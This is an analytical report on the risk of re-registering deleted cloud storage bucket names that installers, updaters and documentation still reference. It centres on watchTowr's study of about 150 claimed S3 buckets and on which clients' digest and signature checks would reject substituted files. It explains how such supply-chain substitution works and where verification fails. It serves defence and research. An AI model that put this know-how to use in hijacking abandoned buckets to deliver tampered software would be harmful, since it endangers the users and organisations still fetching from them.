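# Re-registering deleted cloud storage bucket names that software still fetches from

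## How bucket names work and what happens when a bucket is deleted

Cloud storage lets companies keep files on a provider's machines and reach them over the internet. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells it as Amazon S3, Google as Google Cloud Storage, and Microsoft as part of its Azure cloud. S3 and Google Cloud Storage keep files in named containers called buckets. A file in a bucket is called an object, and its path inside the bucket is its key. Many buckets are private and hold backups, logs or customer records. Others serve files to the public, such as installers, software updates, images for web pages, or infrastructure templates, which specify the machines, permissions and networks a cloud service should create.

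A cloud storage provider builds a bucket's web address from the bucket's name, so all its customers share a global namespace, in which only one bucket can have a given name at a time. S3 has worked this way since its launch in 2006, according to AWS's *Migrate to Amazon S3 account regional namespaces*. When a customer deletes a bucket, the name normally becomes available again, and another customer can re-register it by creating a new bucket with that name.

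Deleting a bucket does not remove the copies of its address that remain in scripts, templates, manuals and forum answers. Each copy is a dangling reference. If someone else re-registers the name, software that follows the reference receives whatever the new holder has put there.

### One bucket from creation to re-registration

Take an invented company, Fernhill, which makes a small program for office printers and wants its customers to be able to download it. Fernhill opens an AWS account and creates a bucket called `amzn-s3-demo-fernhill`. (AWS reserves names with that beginning for examples, so no reader can create this one. For the story's sake it behaves like any other name.)

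AWS's *General purpose bucket naming rules* require a bucket name to have 3 to 63 characters, all of them lowercase letters, digits, periods or hyphens, and to be unique within its partition. AWS groups its regions into four partitions: the standard regions, China, the US government cloud and a separate European cloud. As long as Fernhill's bucket exists, no one else can create a bucket with the same name in the same partition. Fernhill can never rename the bucket or move it to another region.

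Fernhill uploads its program under the key `tools/setup.zip`. The file now has this address:

`amzn-s3-demo-fernhill.s3.us-west-2.amazonaws.com/tools/setup.zip`

From left to right, the parts of the address are the bucket, the service, the region (Oregon), Amazon's domain and the key. S3 also accepts an older style with the bucket name after the first slash, as AWS's *Virtual hosting of buckets* explains. Neither style includes an account number or anything else that belongs to Fernhill alone. S3 looks up the bucket by name, so a request goes to the bucket of whichever customer holds that name at the time. Unit 42's *The Global Namespace Risk*, a June 2026 study from the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the same design at all three big providers and treats it as the root cause of the problem.

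Fernhill then writes the address into an installer script, which fetches `setup.zip` and runs it. A reseller pastes the script into its own setup guide. One customer builds the script into the standard image for new office computers. Fernhill knows about its own copy and perhaps the reseller's.

A few years later, Fernhill moves its downloads elsewhere, and an engineer tidying up the account deletes the bucket. S3 deletes only empty buckets, so the engineer has to delete the files first. According to AWS's *Deleting a general purpose bucket*, AWS cannot restore a deleted bucket. Whoever takes the name later therefore gets none of Fernhill's old files, but can receive the requests that people and machines still send to the old address.

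For now those requests fail. S3 returns a "no such bucket" error, and the installer stops, or continues without the file if its author made the download optional. This is fairly safe, since nothing harmful arrives. A Fernhill engineer who saw the error could work out that an old script was still in use, but the error is public, so a stranger could also see it and work out that the name might be free. Google Cloud warns its customers that anyone can probe for the existence of a bucket.

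The stranger then creates a bucket called `amzn-s3-demo-fernhill` in their own account. Fernhill gets no priority for having held the name before, and the stranger does not need its permission. The new bucket is empty at first, so the installer's request still fails, but now because the file is missing rather than the bucket. Once the stranger uploads any file under the key `tools/setup.zip` and makes it public, the download succeeds.

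The installer and the address have not changed, but the script that had been failing for a year on the office computer starts working again. A monitoring tool that only tested whether the file downloads would record this as a repair.

### What the encrypted connection proves

Most such downloads run over HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, but HTTPS doesn't reveal that a bucket has a new owner because the certificate identifies the storage provider, not the bucket's owner.

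When a program opens an HTTPS connection, the server presents a certificate, which is a statement that ties a cryptographic key to one or more hostnames and is signed by an authority the program already trusts. The program ends the connection if the hostname it requested doesn't match any in the certificate. S3 hosts an enormous number of buckets, so it uses a wildcard instead of a separate certificate for each one. The programmer Ben Nadel gives the entry for S3's original US region as `*.s3.amazonaws.com`, where the asterisk stands for any single label. Fernhill's address doesn't match that entry because it also contains the region, `us-west-2`, but S3 uses a wildcard certificate for addresses of that form too. That wildcard matches Fernhill's bucket and, with one exception, any other customer's.

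The exception is a bucket with a period in its name, such as `testing.example`. A certificate wildcard covers only one level of a domain name, and the period adds another, so the check fails no matter who owns the bucket. AWS still tells customers to work around this by using plain HTTP or doing their own certificate checks.

A successful HTTPS download shows that the server belongs to Amazon S3 and that nobody read or altered the file in transit. Both remain true after the stranger takes over Fernhill's bucket name, because the file still comes from S3 and arrives as the stranger uploaded it. To detect the substitution, the installer would have to check either the file itself or the account that holds the bucket.

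### How the three providers treat a deleted name

On S3, re-registration is documented behaviour. AWS's *Namespaces for general purpose buckets* states that a deleted name becomes available for anyone to re-create, and that the new holder can potentially receive requests meant for the old bucket. The advice that follows is to empty an unwanted bucket and keep it. (Since March 2026 customers have also been able to choose names tied to their own account, which no other account can create, but the shared pool remains the default.)

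A deleted bucket's name doesn't become available immediately, because S3 queues the deletion and the change takes time to reach every region. According to the AWS support article *Why do I get the error "A conflicting conditional operation is currently ..."*, the wait is a few hours in many cases and 48 to 72 hours in some. The delay is a by-product of running a very large distributed system. It doesn't reserve the name for the former owner, who also has to wait and may find that someone else registers it first.

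A deleted bucket's name also may not become available again. AWS's naming rules warn that a customer may not be able to reuse a deleted name "right away, or at all", which could just mean that somebody else has taken it. The version of the rules for AWS's China regions says that the name "might" become available again and that in some cases it never will, but doesn't specify which cases. So a missing S3 bucket is a sign that its name may be claimable, but doesn't guarantee it.

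Google's rules are similar, but the wait is shorter. A deleted bucket's name typically becomes available again within seconds, according to Google Cloud's documentation. If the customer deletes the whole project that contained the bucket, the name may stay locked for weeks or longer. For names that contain a dot, Google requires the customer to prove ownership of the matching web domain. If Fernhill had named its bucket after its own domain, a stranger could not have taken the name without proving ownership of that domain.

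Google also offers soft deletion, which keeps a deleted bucket for a set period so that its owner can restore it. This preserves the files but does not reserve the name. Google Cloud's *Use soft-deleted buckets* explains that if anyone creates a bucket under the same name, the original owner cannot restore the old one until the new one is gone. If the new bucket belongs to a stranger, the stranger decides whether to delete it. An owner who discovers a mistake a day later may therefore find the name taken and be unable to restore the bucket.

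In Azure, the globally unique name belongs instead to the storage account, which holds containers, Azure's counterpart of buckets. Microsoft's *Storage account overview* gives the address as the account name followed by `blob.core.windows.net`. If Fernhill had used Azure and deleted one container but kept the account, no stranger could have claimed the container's name, because only Fernhill could create containers at that address. The risk begins when the customer deletes the account.

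Even then, Microsoft applies a restriction that the standard rules of S3 and Google lack. Microsoft's *Resolve errors for storage account names* states that, for security reasons, Azure denies a request for a recently deleted name when the request comes from a different subscription and tenant. A tenant is roughly one organisation's presence on Azure, and a subscription is a billing unit inside it.

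It is less clear how long the name of a deleted Azure storage account stays reserved. Venkateswarlu (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, wrote that nobody can create a new account under the name for 14 days, after which any Azure customer can. The claim that nobody can take the name during those 14 days looks too strong. Microsoft's *Recover a deleted storage account* states that an account can be recovered within 14 days only if no new account has taken its name, a condition that would be pointless if nobody could take it. Wilson, a practitioner, reports in *Azure Storage Account* that the same tenant can reuse the name immediately but then permanently loses the old account, while another tenant has to wait 14 days.

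Unit 42's researchers deleted an Azure storage account and re-created the name in another subscription of the same tenant, which worked as long as soft deletion was off. They found that Azure blocks reuse by other tenants for several days. Some names stay locked longer. Samuel's *Storage Account Name Taken*, a customer's question on Microsoft's forum, describes two that were still unavailable about a month after deletion. An outsider probably has to wait days or weeks, but colleagues inside the same organisation may not have to wait at all.

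A two-week wait helps against an attacker who watches for deletions and immediately re-registers the names. It also gives an owner who deleted the wrong thing time to notice. It does little for Fernhill, whose installer is still running on customers' machines years later. Old references to Azure names certainly exist. TrendAI, the security company formerly known as Trend Micro, searched a collection from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for dangling Azure names. It judged potential takeovers to be especially numerous for two services, one of them Azure's file storage. It also cautioned that a stranger cannot always claim a name that no longer resolves, which is true of the other providers too.

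### Deleted names, guessed names and forgotten subdomains

A stranger can end up answering requests meant for someone else's bucket in two other ways, which writers often confuse with re-registration.

One is subdomain takeover. Suppose Fernhill had set up `downloads.fernhill.example` as an alias for a bucket of the same name. The alias is a record in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of hostnames, and it stays in place after the bucket is deleted. AWS warns that any AWS user can then create the missing bucket and publish under the alias. Microsoft's *Prevent dangling DNS entries and avoid subdomain takeover* describes the same danger for Azure. This is worse in one respect than what happened to Fernhill, because the stranger's files appear under the company's own domain. But it is easier to fix, because Fernhill controls the DNS record and can remove it.

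The other is bucket squatting, where the stranger claims a name that its intended owner has not yet created. Ian Mckay's *S3 Bucket Namesquatting* (One Cloud Please, July 2019) explains how this works on S3. Companies that operate in many AWS regions often keep one bucket in each, named by a pattern that ends with the region's name. When AWS opens a new region, their software looks for a bucket there too. Anyone who knows the pattern and can guess the new region's name can create that bucket first.

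Mckay had spent more than a year doing this and handing the names back. One template from Sumo Logic, a log analysis company, built the name of its code bucket by adding the region to a fixed prefix, and Mckay registered the Stockholm name before AWS had opened that region. The company changed its template. AWS's own teams had made the same mistake across several services, and he eventually returned 52 buckets to AWS. Five years later, Kadkoda (2024) cited Mckay's post in a talk at the Black Hat security conference, *Breaching AWS Accounts Through Shadow Resources*, and applied the idea to buckets that AWS services create on a customer's behalf. In the talk's example, the names of one customer's buckets in two regions differ only in the region.

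The term "bucket squatting" commonly covers both guessed names and deleted ones. *How to combat bucket squatting in five steps* (Amir and Mulugeta, 2025), written for Google Cloud, uses it for both, and so does Mckay's *Bucketsquatting is (Finally) Dead* (2026), published on One Cloud Please. Looking back on his 2019 post, Mckay describes the problem as deleted names that anyone can register, although that post was about names nobody had yet used. He deserves credit for an early public account of the weakness behind both, which is that S3 software relies on a name that can belong to anybody.

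It is harder to establish who first saw a danger in deleted names specifically. It was never a secret that a deleted name could pass to someone else, but at first this was treated as a scheduling matter. On a forum, ljs.dev (2013) asked how long a deleted S3 name takes to become usable again, and a reply quoted older AWS documentation saying it could take up to an hour before the name could pass to "a new bucket owner".

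The rest of this report is about deleted names, and it discusses guessed names and forgotten subdomains only where they help explain deleted ones. A company can avoid squatting by creating its buckets before it ships software that expects them, and it can prevent a subdomain takeover by editing its own DNS. Fernhill has no such remedy once the name is gone, because the references that matter are in a reseller's guide and a customer's disk image, and it has no list of them. Amir and Mulugeta observe that cloud customers often fail to remove a deleted bucket's name even from their own documentation. The security firm watchTowr registered about 150 names like Fernhill's to measure how much traffic they still receive.

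## What researchers saw when they claimed 150 abandoned buckets

watchTowr had already studied abandoned infrastructure by registering expired web domains, and in November 2024 it turned to S3. The idea came from a dead link, according to watchTowr's *8 Million Requests Later, We Made The SolarWinds Supply Chain Attack Look*. A researcher tried to open a PDF on an antivirus company's website and got S3's "no such bucket" error instead. Anyone who took over that name could have replaced one PDF, which the researchers considered a minor problem. They wanted to know whether software was still fetching files from missing buckets too.

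watchTowr registered about 150 abandoned bucket names, and over two months the new buckets received more than 8 million requests. The project cost a little over $400. When watchTowr published the results in February 2025, it compared the potential damage to the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which Russian spies hid malicious code in updates to a widely used network management product. The totals are probably sound, but it is much harder to work out from them how many computers were at risk.

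### How watchTowr chose the buckets

The researchers began with six kinds of material that might depend on a bucket: container applications (programs packaged with everything they need to run), tools that build and deploy software, source code repositories, mobile apps, software documentation and deployment instructions. They limited the search to buckets that seemed to have belonged to governments, Fortune 500 companies, technology companies, security companies or major open-source projects. They reasoned that these owners have many users, so a problem with one bucket would affect many people.

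watchTowr sells a service that scans its clients' internet-facing systems for weaknesses. For this study it adapted part of that service to look at the internet in general. Over two months the tool worked through a large amount of data, including web pages, and alerted the researchers whenever it found a reference to a bucket that no longer existed. If the name looked interesting, they registered it by typing it into the ordinary form. They did not watch for deletions or race anyone for a name.

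One of the names may never have belonged to the organisation it suggests. The documentation for an add-on related to Anaconda, a software distribution popular in data science, pointed to an installer in a bucket called `airgap.svc.anaconda.com`. watchTowr could not tell whether Anaconda had once owned that bucket or somebody had mistakenly added Amazon's domain to the end of an ordinary website address. If it was a mistake, the bucket had no previous owner, and the case is closer to bucket squatting than to re-registration.

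The researchers turned on logging for each bucket, which recorded each request's source address, the bucket, and the path and name of the requested file. They did not serve any substitute files, so the programs and people making the requests got an error, much as they had before the researchers took over the names. Benjamin Harris, watchTowr's chief executive, compared the position to buying a house and still receiving the previous owners' mail, and told The Record's *Researchers warn of risks tied to abandoned cloud storage buckets* that his team had neither read the letters nor replied to them.

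The $400 covered S3 and the two AWS services that recorded and searched the logs, or roughly $3 a bucket. It doesn't include the scanning tool, which watchTowr largely had already, or the researchers' time. CyberScoop's *Here's all the ways an abandoned cloud instance can cause security issues* describes the work as lasting four months. S3 also charges for data sent out to the internet, and watchTowr sent almost none. Serving complete disk images to thousands of machines could cost an attacker far more than $400, though the expense would not have stopped a serious one.

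### What people and programs requested

The logs contained requests for software updates, ready-to-run programs for Windows, Linux and macOS, and virtual machine images, which are complete copies of a computer's disk. Other requests were for scripts used in web pages, infrastructure templates, and configuration files for VPN appliances, the devices that let employees connect to an office network from outside.

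Some of the dangling references were links for people to click. The US cybersecurity agency CISA still had a 2012 advisory on its website that linked to a patch in a deleted bucket. The patch was for software that controls heating and cooling in large buildings. In its published manual, one VPN vendor told customers to download an archive from a deleted bucket and load it into AWS.

Other references were inside software that nobody was watching. A large antivirus company had moved the updates for its Linux product to a new address and given up the old bucket, but existing installations kept requesting updates from it. (Linux package managers check signatures, so watchTowr judged that it could not have used this bucket to infect them.)

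The strangest case also involved the VPN vendor whose manual watchTowr had found. Many requests arrived for a file called `baseconfig`, apparently from new VPN appliances that AWS had started automatically and that were looking for their initial configuration. watchTowr searched several versions of the vendor's firmware for the address but did not find it. It asked the vendor, which cooperated on other matters but never explained where the requests came from. Fernhill, the invented company from the previous section, knew about its own copy of the address, but watchTowr never found the copy that caused these requests.

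### How much an IP address reveals

watchTowr's list of requesters is the most alarming part of the study. It includes government networks in the United States, Britain, Poland, Australia, South Korea, Turkey, Taiwan and Chile, with NASA and several laboratories among the American ones. It also includes military networks, Fortune 100 companies, banks, universities, casinos, security companies and a major payment card network. watchTowr did not reveal which networks had requested files from which bucket, so that nobody could use the information to pick a target. That was responsible, but it means that a reader can't tell whether NASA's network requested an infrastructure template or a decorative script for a web page.

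The researchers identified networks from IP addresses, the numbers assigned to internet connections. WHOIS, a public register, shows which organisation holds a block of addresses. A reverse DNS record gives a hostname the holder has assigned to an address. Neither identifies a person or a machine. An address in a university's block could belong to the payroll server or to a student's phone on the campus Wi-Fi. A bank employee working at home may appear as a customer of a broadband company, and a bank's cloud servers may appear under Amazon's name. The list could therefore miss important organisations. watchTowr admits that in almost all cases it could not confirm who was behind a request, and that providers usually assign the addresses dynamically.

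The evidence is better for a few addresses, whose reverse DNS names looked like those of live card-processing servers at the payment company. Those addresses had requested a program for managing virtual machines. A hostname that a company chose for its own server is more specific than the registration of a whole address block, but watchTowr wrote only that these "appear to be" such servers.

Most requests were anonymous, but when a program uses AWS credentials to fetch a file, the log can record the account or role behind them, which is the best evidence of who sent the request. Some requests for one VPN vendor's infrastructure template came from AWS usernames at the vendor's email domain. watchTowr could therefore tie these requests to specific employees, who were trying to set up systems from a bucket their employer no longer held.

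Some visitors probably had no connection to the old software and were just looking for open buckets. Izhikevich, Voelker and colleagues measured this kind of scanning by setting up hundreds of decoy S3 buckets. *Using honeybuckets to characterize cloud storage scanning in the wild* (2024), on the blog of the Asia-Pacific address registry APNIC, reports that their pilot study of more than 100 buckets drew unsolicited visits from 6,567 IP addresses. Visitors found the buckets by guessing their names, and paid most attention to those named after companies. watchTowr was deliberately collecting names associated with well-known organisations, so it should have attracted scanners too. It doesn't say whether it excluded their requests from the 8 million.

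Some scanners belong to respectable organisations. In a later part of the decoy experiment, one visitor found a bucket named after a financial institution, downloaded a document and tried to use the login details in it, all within three minutes. The visitor's addresses traced back to a company that sells security testing. Some of the security companies that watchTowr lists among its requesters may therefore have been doing much the same thing as watchTowr.

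The file requested helps to distinguish old software from people guessing bucket names. Someone who has guessed a name doesn't know what is in the bucket and would normally start by requesting a list of its contents, while old software requests a particular key directly. A request for a specific version of a specific installer probably came from a real reference, though it could have come from a web crawler following an old link.

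Two of the log entries that watchTowr printed seem to be weaker evidence than it took them for. It interpreted both using the user agent, a line of text that identifies the requesting program but that the sender can set to anything. The first request was for a virtual machine image, and watchTowr concluded that somebody was building a machine with Vagrant, a tool for that purpose. But the user agent identifies the program as a "box verifier" at Vagrant's online catalogue (a box is a packaged image), which sounds like an automated test of whether the link works rather than someone building a machine. The second request was for the Mac installer of an app called Houseparty. watchTowr concluded that an ordinary user was downloading the app because the user agent was a web browser's. But the user agent listed Windows as the operating system, and a Mac installer doesn't run on Windows. Someone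 may have been downloading the file for another computer, but a crawler using a common browser's name seems at least as likely.

### How many machines made 8 million requests

It is easy to read "8 million requests" as something close to 8 million computers, but programs that check for updates do so again and again. A client that checks twice an hour makes 48 requests a day, or 2,880 in 60 days. About 2,800 such clients would produce all 8 million. The answer changes enormously with the rate:

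| How often each client makes a request | Requests per client in 60 days | Clients needed for 8 million requests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Every minute | 86,400 | about 93 |
| Twice an hour | 2,880 | about 2,800 |
| Once a day | 60 | about 133,000 |
| Once only | 1 | 8 million |

A single badly configured program can generate far more requests than watchTowr received. Willison (2024), in *How an empty S3 bucket can make your AWS bill explode*, describes how Maciej Pocwierz accidentally gave a new bucket the same name that a widely used program had as a placeholder. The bucket received 100 million upload requests in one day.

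watchTowr does not give the number of distinct addresses across all its buckets, which would have been more useful than the number of requests. It does give figures for two Mac applications. Houseparty was the front end to a social network that shut down in 2021, and almost 3,000 addresses were still requesting files from its old bucket. GitUp, a tool for managing source code, is still popular, and tens of thousands of addresses requested its update information. GitUp alone therefore rules out the top rows of the table as an explanation for the whole total. If 20,000 copies checked once a day, they would account for 1.2 million requests, or 15% of the total.

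The number of addresses can overstate or understate the number of machines. If a home broadband provider changed each customer's address once a week, one Mac would use eight or nine addresses in 60 days, and Houseparty's 3,000 addresses could represent only about 350 computers. But 200 Macs sharing one office internet connection would usually count as a single address. APNIC reports that 94.6% of the actors in the decoy experiment used only one address, while one used 45, some of them from VPN services and the anonymity network Tor. Those actors were people and programs hunting for buckets, so the percentage may not apply to laptops that move between home, office and café.

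The largest figure for a single type of file was more than a million requests for files that list the components needed to build a Java program. watchTowr attributes these to "hundreds" of build servers, the machines that turn source code into finished software, but doesn't explain how it counted them. If there were fewer than a thousand, each made more than 1,000 requests on average, so the request total is a very inflated measure of the number of machines. But the number of machines could also be a poor guide to the harm. Each server may build software for many other people, so a few hundred of them could matter more than 3,000 copies of a defunct social app.

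### How long a reference lasts

watchTowr used a bucket called `mozilla-games` to estimate how long the problem had gone unnoticed. The bucket once held installers for Emscripten, an open-source compiler that produces programs able to run in a web browser. After watchTowr registered the name, its log showed a request for `emsdk-1.5.6.1-full.exe`, the first release of the installer. The researchers then searched the project's public history and found that its developers had removed the bucket from their documentation in March 2015. More than nine years later, someone or something was still requesting a file from it.

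watchTowr inferred from this, in what it called an educated guess, that an attacker could have claimed the bucket at any point in those nine years, and CyberScoop repeated the claim. That doesn't follow, because the March 2015 change only removed a link from one set of documents. A project can stop advertising an address and still keep the bucket, and therefore its name, for years. watchTowr concedes that only Amazon knows for certain when the bucket was deleted.

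The project was still using the bucket two years later, according to its mailing list. In May, Postmann (2017) reported in *emsdk install latest* that Emscripten's own tool had failed to download the compiler from `mozilla-games` with the error "access denied". Another user tried the address without the hyphen and got "no such bucket". Jukka Jylänki, one of Emscripten's developers, replied that the hyphen belonged there and that a download from the bucket worked for him. On 13 June, Jylänki (2017) told users in *New Emsdk version for 1.37.13, also, running "emsdk update" might silently exit* to fetch the current installers from the same bucket.

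So an attacker had at most about seven and a half years to register the name, from June 2017 until watchTowr registered it in the winter of 2024–25. The period could have been much shorter.

The link also remained in some places after 2015. A copy of Emscripten's README, the introductory document that accompanies its source code, still lists that first installer at its old address under "Archived Releases". The copy mentions version 1.37.9, the latest in May 2017, so it dates from then or later. watchTowr also found the bucket's address in source code for Android development tools. A request in 2024 could have come from any of these, so it is less surprising that somebody wanted an installer from the project's earliest days.

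The maintainers of at least one other project found a similar problem themselves. In *[security] Build script points to an unclaimed s3 bucket*, they removed a bucket's address from a script that relied on Emscripten. They didn't name the bucket, but it was probably `mozilla-games`. Their script would have rejected a substituted file because it compared each download with a digest, a short value computed from the file's contents. They removed the address anyway, in case a future maintainer saw the mismatch and updated the digest to match the substituted file.

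The case is weaker evidence than watchTowr thought of how long attackers had to act, but it still supports the point that people and programs can keep using an address for most of a decade after its owner removes it from the official instructions.

### What the sample can't measure

watchTowr wanted to demonstrate a problem, and it succeeded. Its figures are a poor basis for estimating how common the problem is. The researchers looked for buckets with important owners, registered the names that interested them, and then published the most interesting results. Each step makes the remaining cases more dramatic than the average deleted bucket.

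They also don't report how many references their tool examined, how many missing buckets it found, or how many of the names they registered received no useful traffic. Without those figures, Fernhill couldn't use the study to estimate the chance that anyone is still requesting files from its own deleted bucket.

The average of about 53,000 requests per bucket (8 million across 150 buckets) is close to meaningless because requests were spread unevenly. The files for building Java programs received more than a million requests, while one script for web pages received about 2,000. watchTowr also registered the buckets one at a time as it found them, so some may have collected requests for longer than others.

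watchTowr has a commercial interest in the result because it sells a service that looks for weaknesses of this kind. Its article ends with an invitation to request a demonstration. The company published selected log entries but not the full logs, and nobody can now repeat the measurement on the same buckets. The press coverage doesn't add independent support for the totals. Schneier (2025), a well-known security writer, accepted the 8 million figure in *Delivering Malware Through Abandoned Amazon S3 Buckets* and called the situation worse than SolarWinds in scope, but he relied on watchTowr's article, as the news sites did.

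The affected organisations' responses are better evidence, and they leave little reason to doubt that the requests arrived. CISA removed its link, and one of the VPN vendors took its buckets back. AWS objected to watchTowr's conduct and denied that S3 was at fault. But in its statement for TechTarget's *WatchTowr warns abandoned S3 buckets pose supply chain risk*, it did not dispute the figures, and it agreed that customers had deleted buckets that other people's applications still referred to.

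The requests show that clients tried to fetch files, but not that an attack would have worked. Because watchTowr served nothing, it never learned whether clients would have accepted a substitute file, let alone run it. Its comparison with SolarWinds assumes that a large share would have done both. In some of its own examples, such as the antivirus company's Linux updates, a substitute would have failed the signature check.

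### What happened to the buckets afterwards

By the end of the study, watchTowr held about 150 bucket names that it could not safely give up. If it had deleted the buckets after publishing some of their names, any reader could have registered those names. But it didn't want to maintain the buckets forever.

AWS agreed to take almost all of the buckets and blocked anyone from creating them again, which security researchers call sinkholing. watchTowr returned a few to their original owners, but only where it already knew the vendor's security team. It considered this too risky as a general policy because it would have had to find the right person in a company of 20,000, and a mistake could have handed a useful bucket to a dishonest employee. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre introduced the researchers to the teams they needed.

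AWS complained that watchTowr had done the research without notifying it. It asks researchers to contact its security programme before they begin. CyberScoop writes that watchTowr contacted AWS during the work. Both accounts can be true if the first contact came after the researchers had started registering names. Harris urged AWS to stop anyone from registering a previously used name, but AWS pointed instead to the ownership check it already offers.

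Blocking the names prevents anyone from using those 150 buckets in an attack, but it doesn't remove the references to them. Schneier points out that a vendor who loses an update bucket can no longer send a fix through it, and often can't find out who still runs the old software. The remaining copies will keep requesting updates from the old address, so the vendor has to reach their owners some other way.

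## Which programs would have accepted a substituted file

If watchTowr had put files in its buckets, some of the programs requesting them would have rejected the files, and others would have run them immediately. A well-designed program checks a download against something it already trusts before installing, running or displaying it. Many programs don't. The logs record only requests, so identifying these programs requires looking at how each one works.

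### What digests and signatures prove

The simplest check compares the downloaded file's digest with the digest of the genuine file. The usual method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a digest of 64 hexadecimal characters. Changing one byte changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same digest as the first. If Fernhill's installer script had contained the digest of the genuine `setup.zip`, it could have computed the digest of the file it downloaded and stopped when the two didn't match.

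This check works only if the expected digest comes from somewhere the stranger doesn't control. Many projects publish the digest in a small file next to the download. If both files are in the bucket, the stranger can replace both, and the check passes. Such a digest still catches a damaged download, but it is useless against re-registration. The *Checksum Requirements* for Homebrew, a popular package manager for Macs, tell packagers not to copy a digest from an untrusted mirror.

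A digest matches only one version of a file, which is awkward for software that changes every month. Signatures solve this problem. The developer signs each release with a secret private key and gives out the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature on any future version. The public key can't be used to produce new signatures.

The public key has to come from outside the bucket too. If Fernhill's installer fetched the key from the same bucket as the program, the stranger could supply their own key and a file signed with it. A program that already has the developer's key from its first installation isn't vulnerable to this.

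A file can pass either check and still be harmful. A matching digest means only that the file is the one somebody recorded earlier, and a valid signature means only that the key holder approved it. A signature also doesn't show that the file is recent, so a stranger who had kept an old signed release with a known flaw could serve it.

### Linux packages

The best-protected clients in the logs were apt and yum, the standard tools for installing and updating software on two large families of Linux systems. Both were requesting updates for the antivirus product whose maker had given up its bucket. In the requests that watchTowr printed, apt requested `Release` from a directory for Ubuntu 16, and yum requested `repomd.xml` from a directory for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7.

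With apt, the vendor signs the `Release` file. That file contains the digest of each package list, and each package list contains the digests of the packages, so one signature protects them all. Someone who re-registered the bucket could not have signed their own `Release` file without the vendor's private key, so apt would have rejected it.

watchTowr traces this protection back to a key on the Linux installation disc. That is right for the packages of the Linux distribution itself. An antivirus company's key normally arrives later, when an administrator first sets up the product, but it is still on the machine long before the bucket changes hands.

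yum usually works a little differently. It checks the signature on each package, and a separate setting, off by default, covers the metadata. A false `repomd.xml` might therefore have got through, and yum might have believed that a new version existed, but it would have refused to install the package. Administrators can also turn off signature checks for a particular repository, and nothing in the request would reveal that they had.

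### Mac updates and false release notes

Many Mac applications update themselves with Sparkle, a library that developers build into them. By default, the application fetches a feed once a day, normally called `appcast.xml`, which lists the available versions and where to download them. If a newer version is available, Sparkle shows the user the release notes and offers to install it.

Sparkle checks that an update comes from the same developer as the installed application before installing it. Sparkle's *Basic Setup* advises developers to sign with both an Apple developer certificate and a separate Sparkle key, whose public half goes inside the application. A stranger who took over the bucket behind GitUp's feed could therefore announce a new version, but couldn't produce one that existing copies would install.

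The feed had no signature, though, and the application shows the feed's release notes in its update window. A stranger could use those notes to say that automatic updates had stopped working and that users should download a fresh copy from another address. watchTowr considered this an unusually effective trick. It quotes a developer whose Mac was infected through HandBrake, a video converter, after the update window told him to download a new copy manually. He recalled getting past a suspicious password request, and probably a macOS security warning, without much thought.

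watchTowr presents the HandBrake case as the same attack carried out for real. The quoted account doesn't support that. The malware came from a compromised download mirror, and nothing in the account suggests that anyone had forged the notice. It does show that an experienced user will follow such a notice, which is most of what the trick requires.

Developers can now close this gap by making Sparkle require a valid signature on the feed and the release notes, an option added in version 2.9, after the study. The option is off by default, and using it also requires turning on a second setting, which makes Sparkle verify an update before unpacking it. Developers must then sign the feed again with every release, according to Sparkle's *Publishing an update*.

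Sparkle has a fallback for developers who lose their signing key. If the feed keeps failing the check for 20 days, Sparkle starts offering updates from it anyway, but hides the release notes and doesn't support announcements that contain only information. A stranger who waited 20 days would therefore still be unable to show users the false instructions.

None of this helps the applications in watchTowr's logs, whose requests listed Sparkle versions including 1.18.1, 1.19.1 and 1.24.0. Each application includes its own copy of Sparkle, so it gets a newer one only by updating itself, which it can't do through a bucket its developer has lost.

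### One recipe with and without a digest

Sparkle's signature check protects people who already have the application. The GitUp bucket also held the complete program as `GitUp.zip`, and a new user downloading it would have no earlier copy to compare it with.

One way to install GitUp is through Homebrew, which works from short recipes. A recipe for a ready-made Mac application, which Homebrew calls a cask, gives the version, the download address and usually the expected digest. Old copies of the GitUp recipe survive, and they show the same address with a succession of digests:

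| Recipe | GitUp version | Download address | First characters of the digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2017 | 1.0.8 | `stable/GitUp.zip` in the bucket | `dfc7572c` |
| 27 September 2017 | 1.0.9 | the same | `a9d43f6b` |
| 2 March 2018 | 1.0.11 | the same | `3cd4b67b` |
| Later, date unknown | not known | the same bucket | none (`no_check`) |
| Recent | 1.4.3 | a GitHub address containing the version number | `f0f1896d` |

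If a stranger had taken over the bucket and uploaded an altered `GitUp.zip`, Homebrew would not have installed it. The recipe that Homebrew (2018) published in March of that year lists the file's expected digest, which begins with `3cd4b67b`. Homebrew would have downloaded the altered file, computed a different digest and reported a mismatch. The stranger couldn't have changed the expected digest, because the recipe came from Homebrew's own repository.

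The later recipe, which watchTowr found, turned off Homebrew's check of the downloaded file, so an altered file would have gone straight into the user's applications folder. Little else would have stopped it. In the 2018 version, a comment dated February 2016 records that the bucket's address "was verified as official when first introduced to the cask", and nothing in the recipe would have prompted anyone to check the address again.

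The one remaining obstacle would have been Gatekeeper, a macOS security feature. Homebrew marks these downloads so that Gatekeeper examines them when the user first opens them. Gatekeeper looks for a certificate that Apple issued to a registered developer and for a record that Apple has scanned the program for known malware. For a recipe without a digest, Gatekeeper can be the main check that doesn't depend on the download server.

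Gatekeeper is a weaker check than Sparkle's because it accepts software from any registered developer. A stranger with their own certificate could get malware past it if Apple's scan didn't recognise the malware. watchTowr's description of `GitUp.zip` as unsigned doesn't show whether the application inside was signed, because developers normally sign the application and not the zip file.

### What a fixed digest costs

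The table shows why packagers are tempted to skip the digest check, a practice watchTowr makes fun of. GitUp's developers put each new version at the same address, so after every release nobody could install GitUp through Homebrew until somebody replaced the digest in the recipe. This happened twice in eight days in September 2017 (Homebrew, 2017; Homebrew, 2017).

Homebrew's *Cask Cookbook* allows `no_check` when a digest is impractical, for example because the address stays the same between releases. The better solution is to use an address that contains the version number, as GitUp's recipe now does, so that the file there never needs to change. Packagers can request such an address, but only the software's developer can provide it.

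Users also get used to false alarms. Kato (2023) reported on the forum of the note-taking application Inkdrop that a new version wouldn't install because the digest didn't match. He guessed that the developer had replaced the file in place, and suggested that somebody send Homebrew the correct value. He was probably right, but a hijacked download would have produced the same error. In *SHA changed on the release*, a thread on the forum of the game engine Defold, the developers explained that they continuously replace the files of a release. The packager replied with a plan to either read the current digest from GitHub automatically or disable the check. Reading the digest from GitHub still gives some protection if the files are in a bucket and the digest is stored elsewhere.

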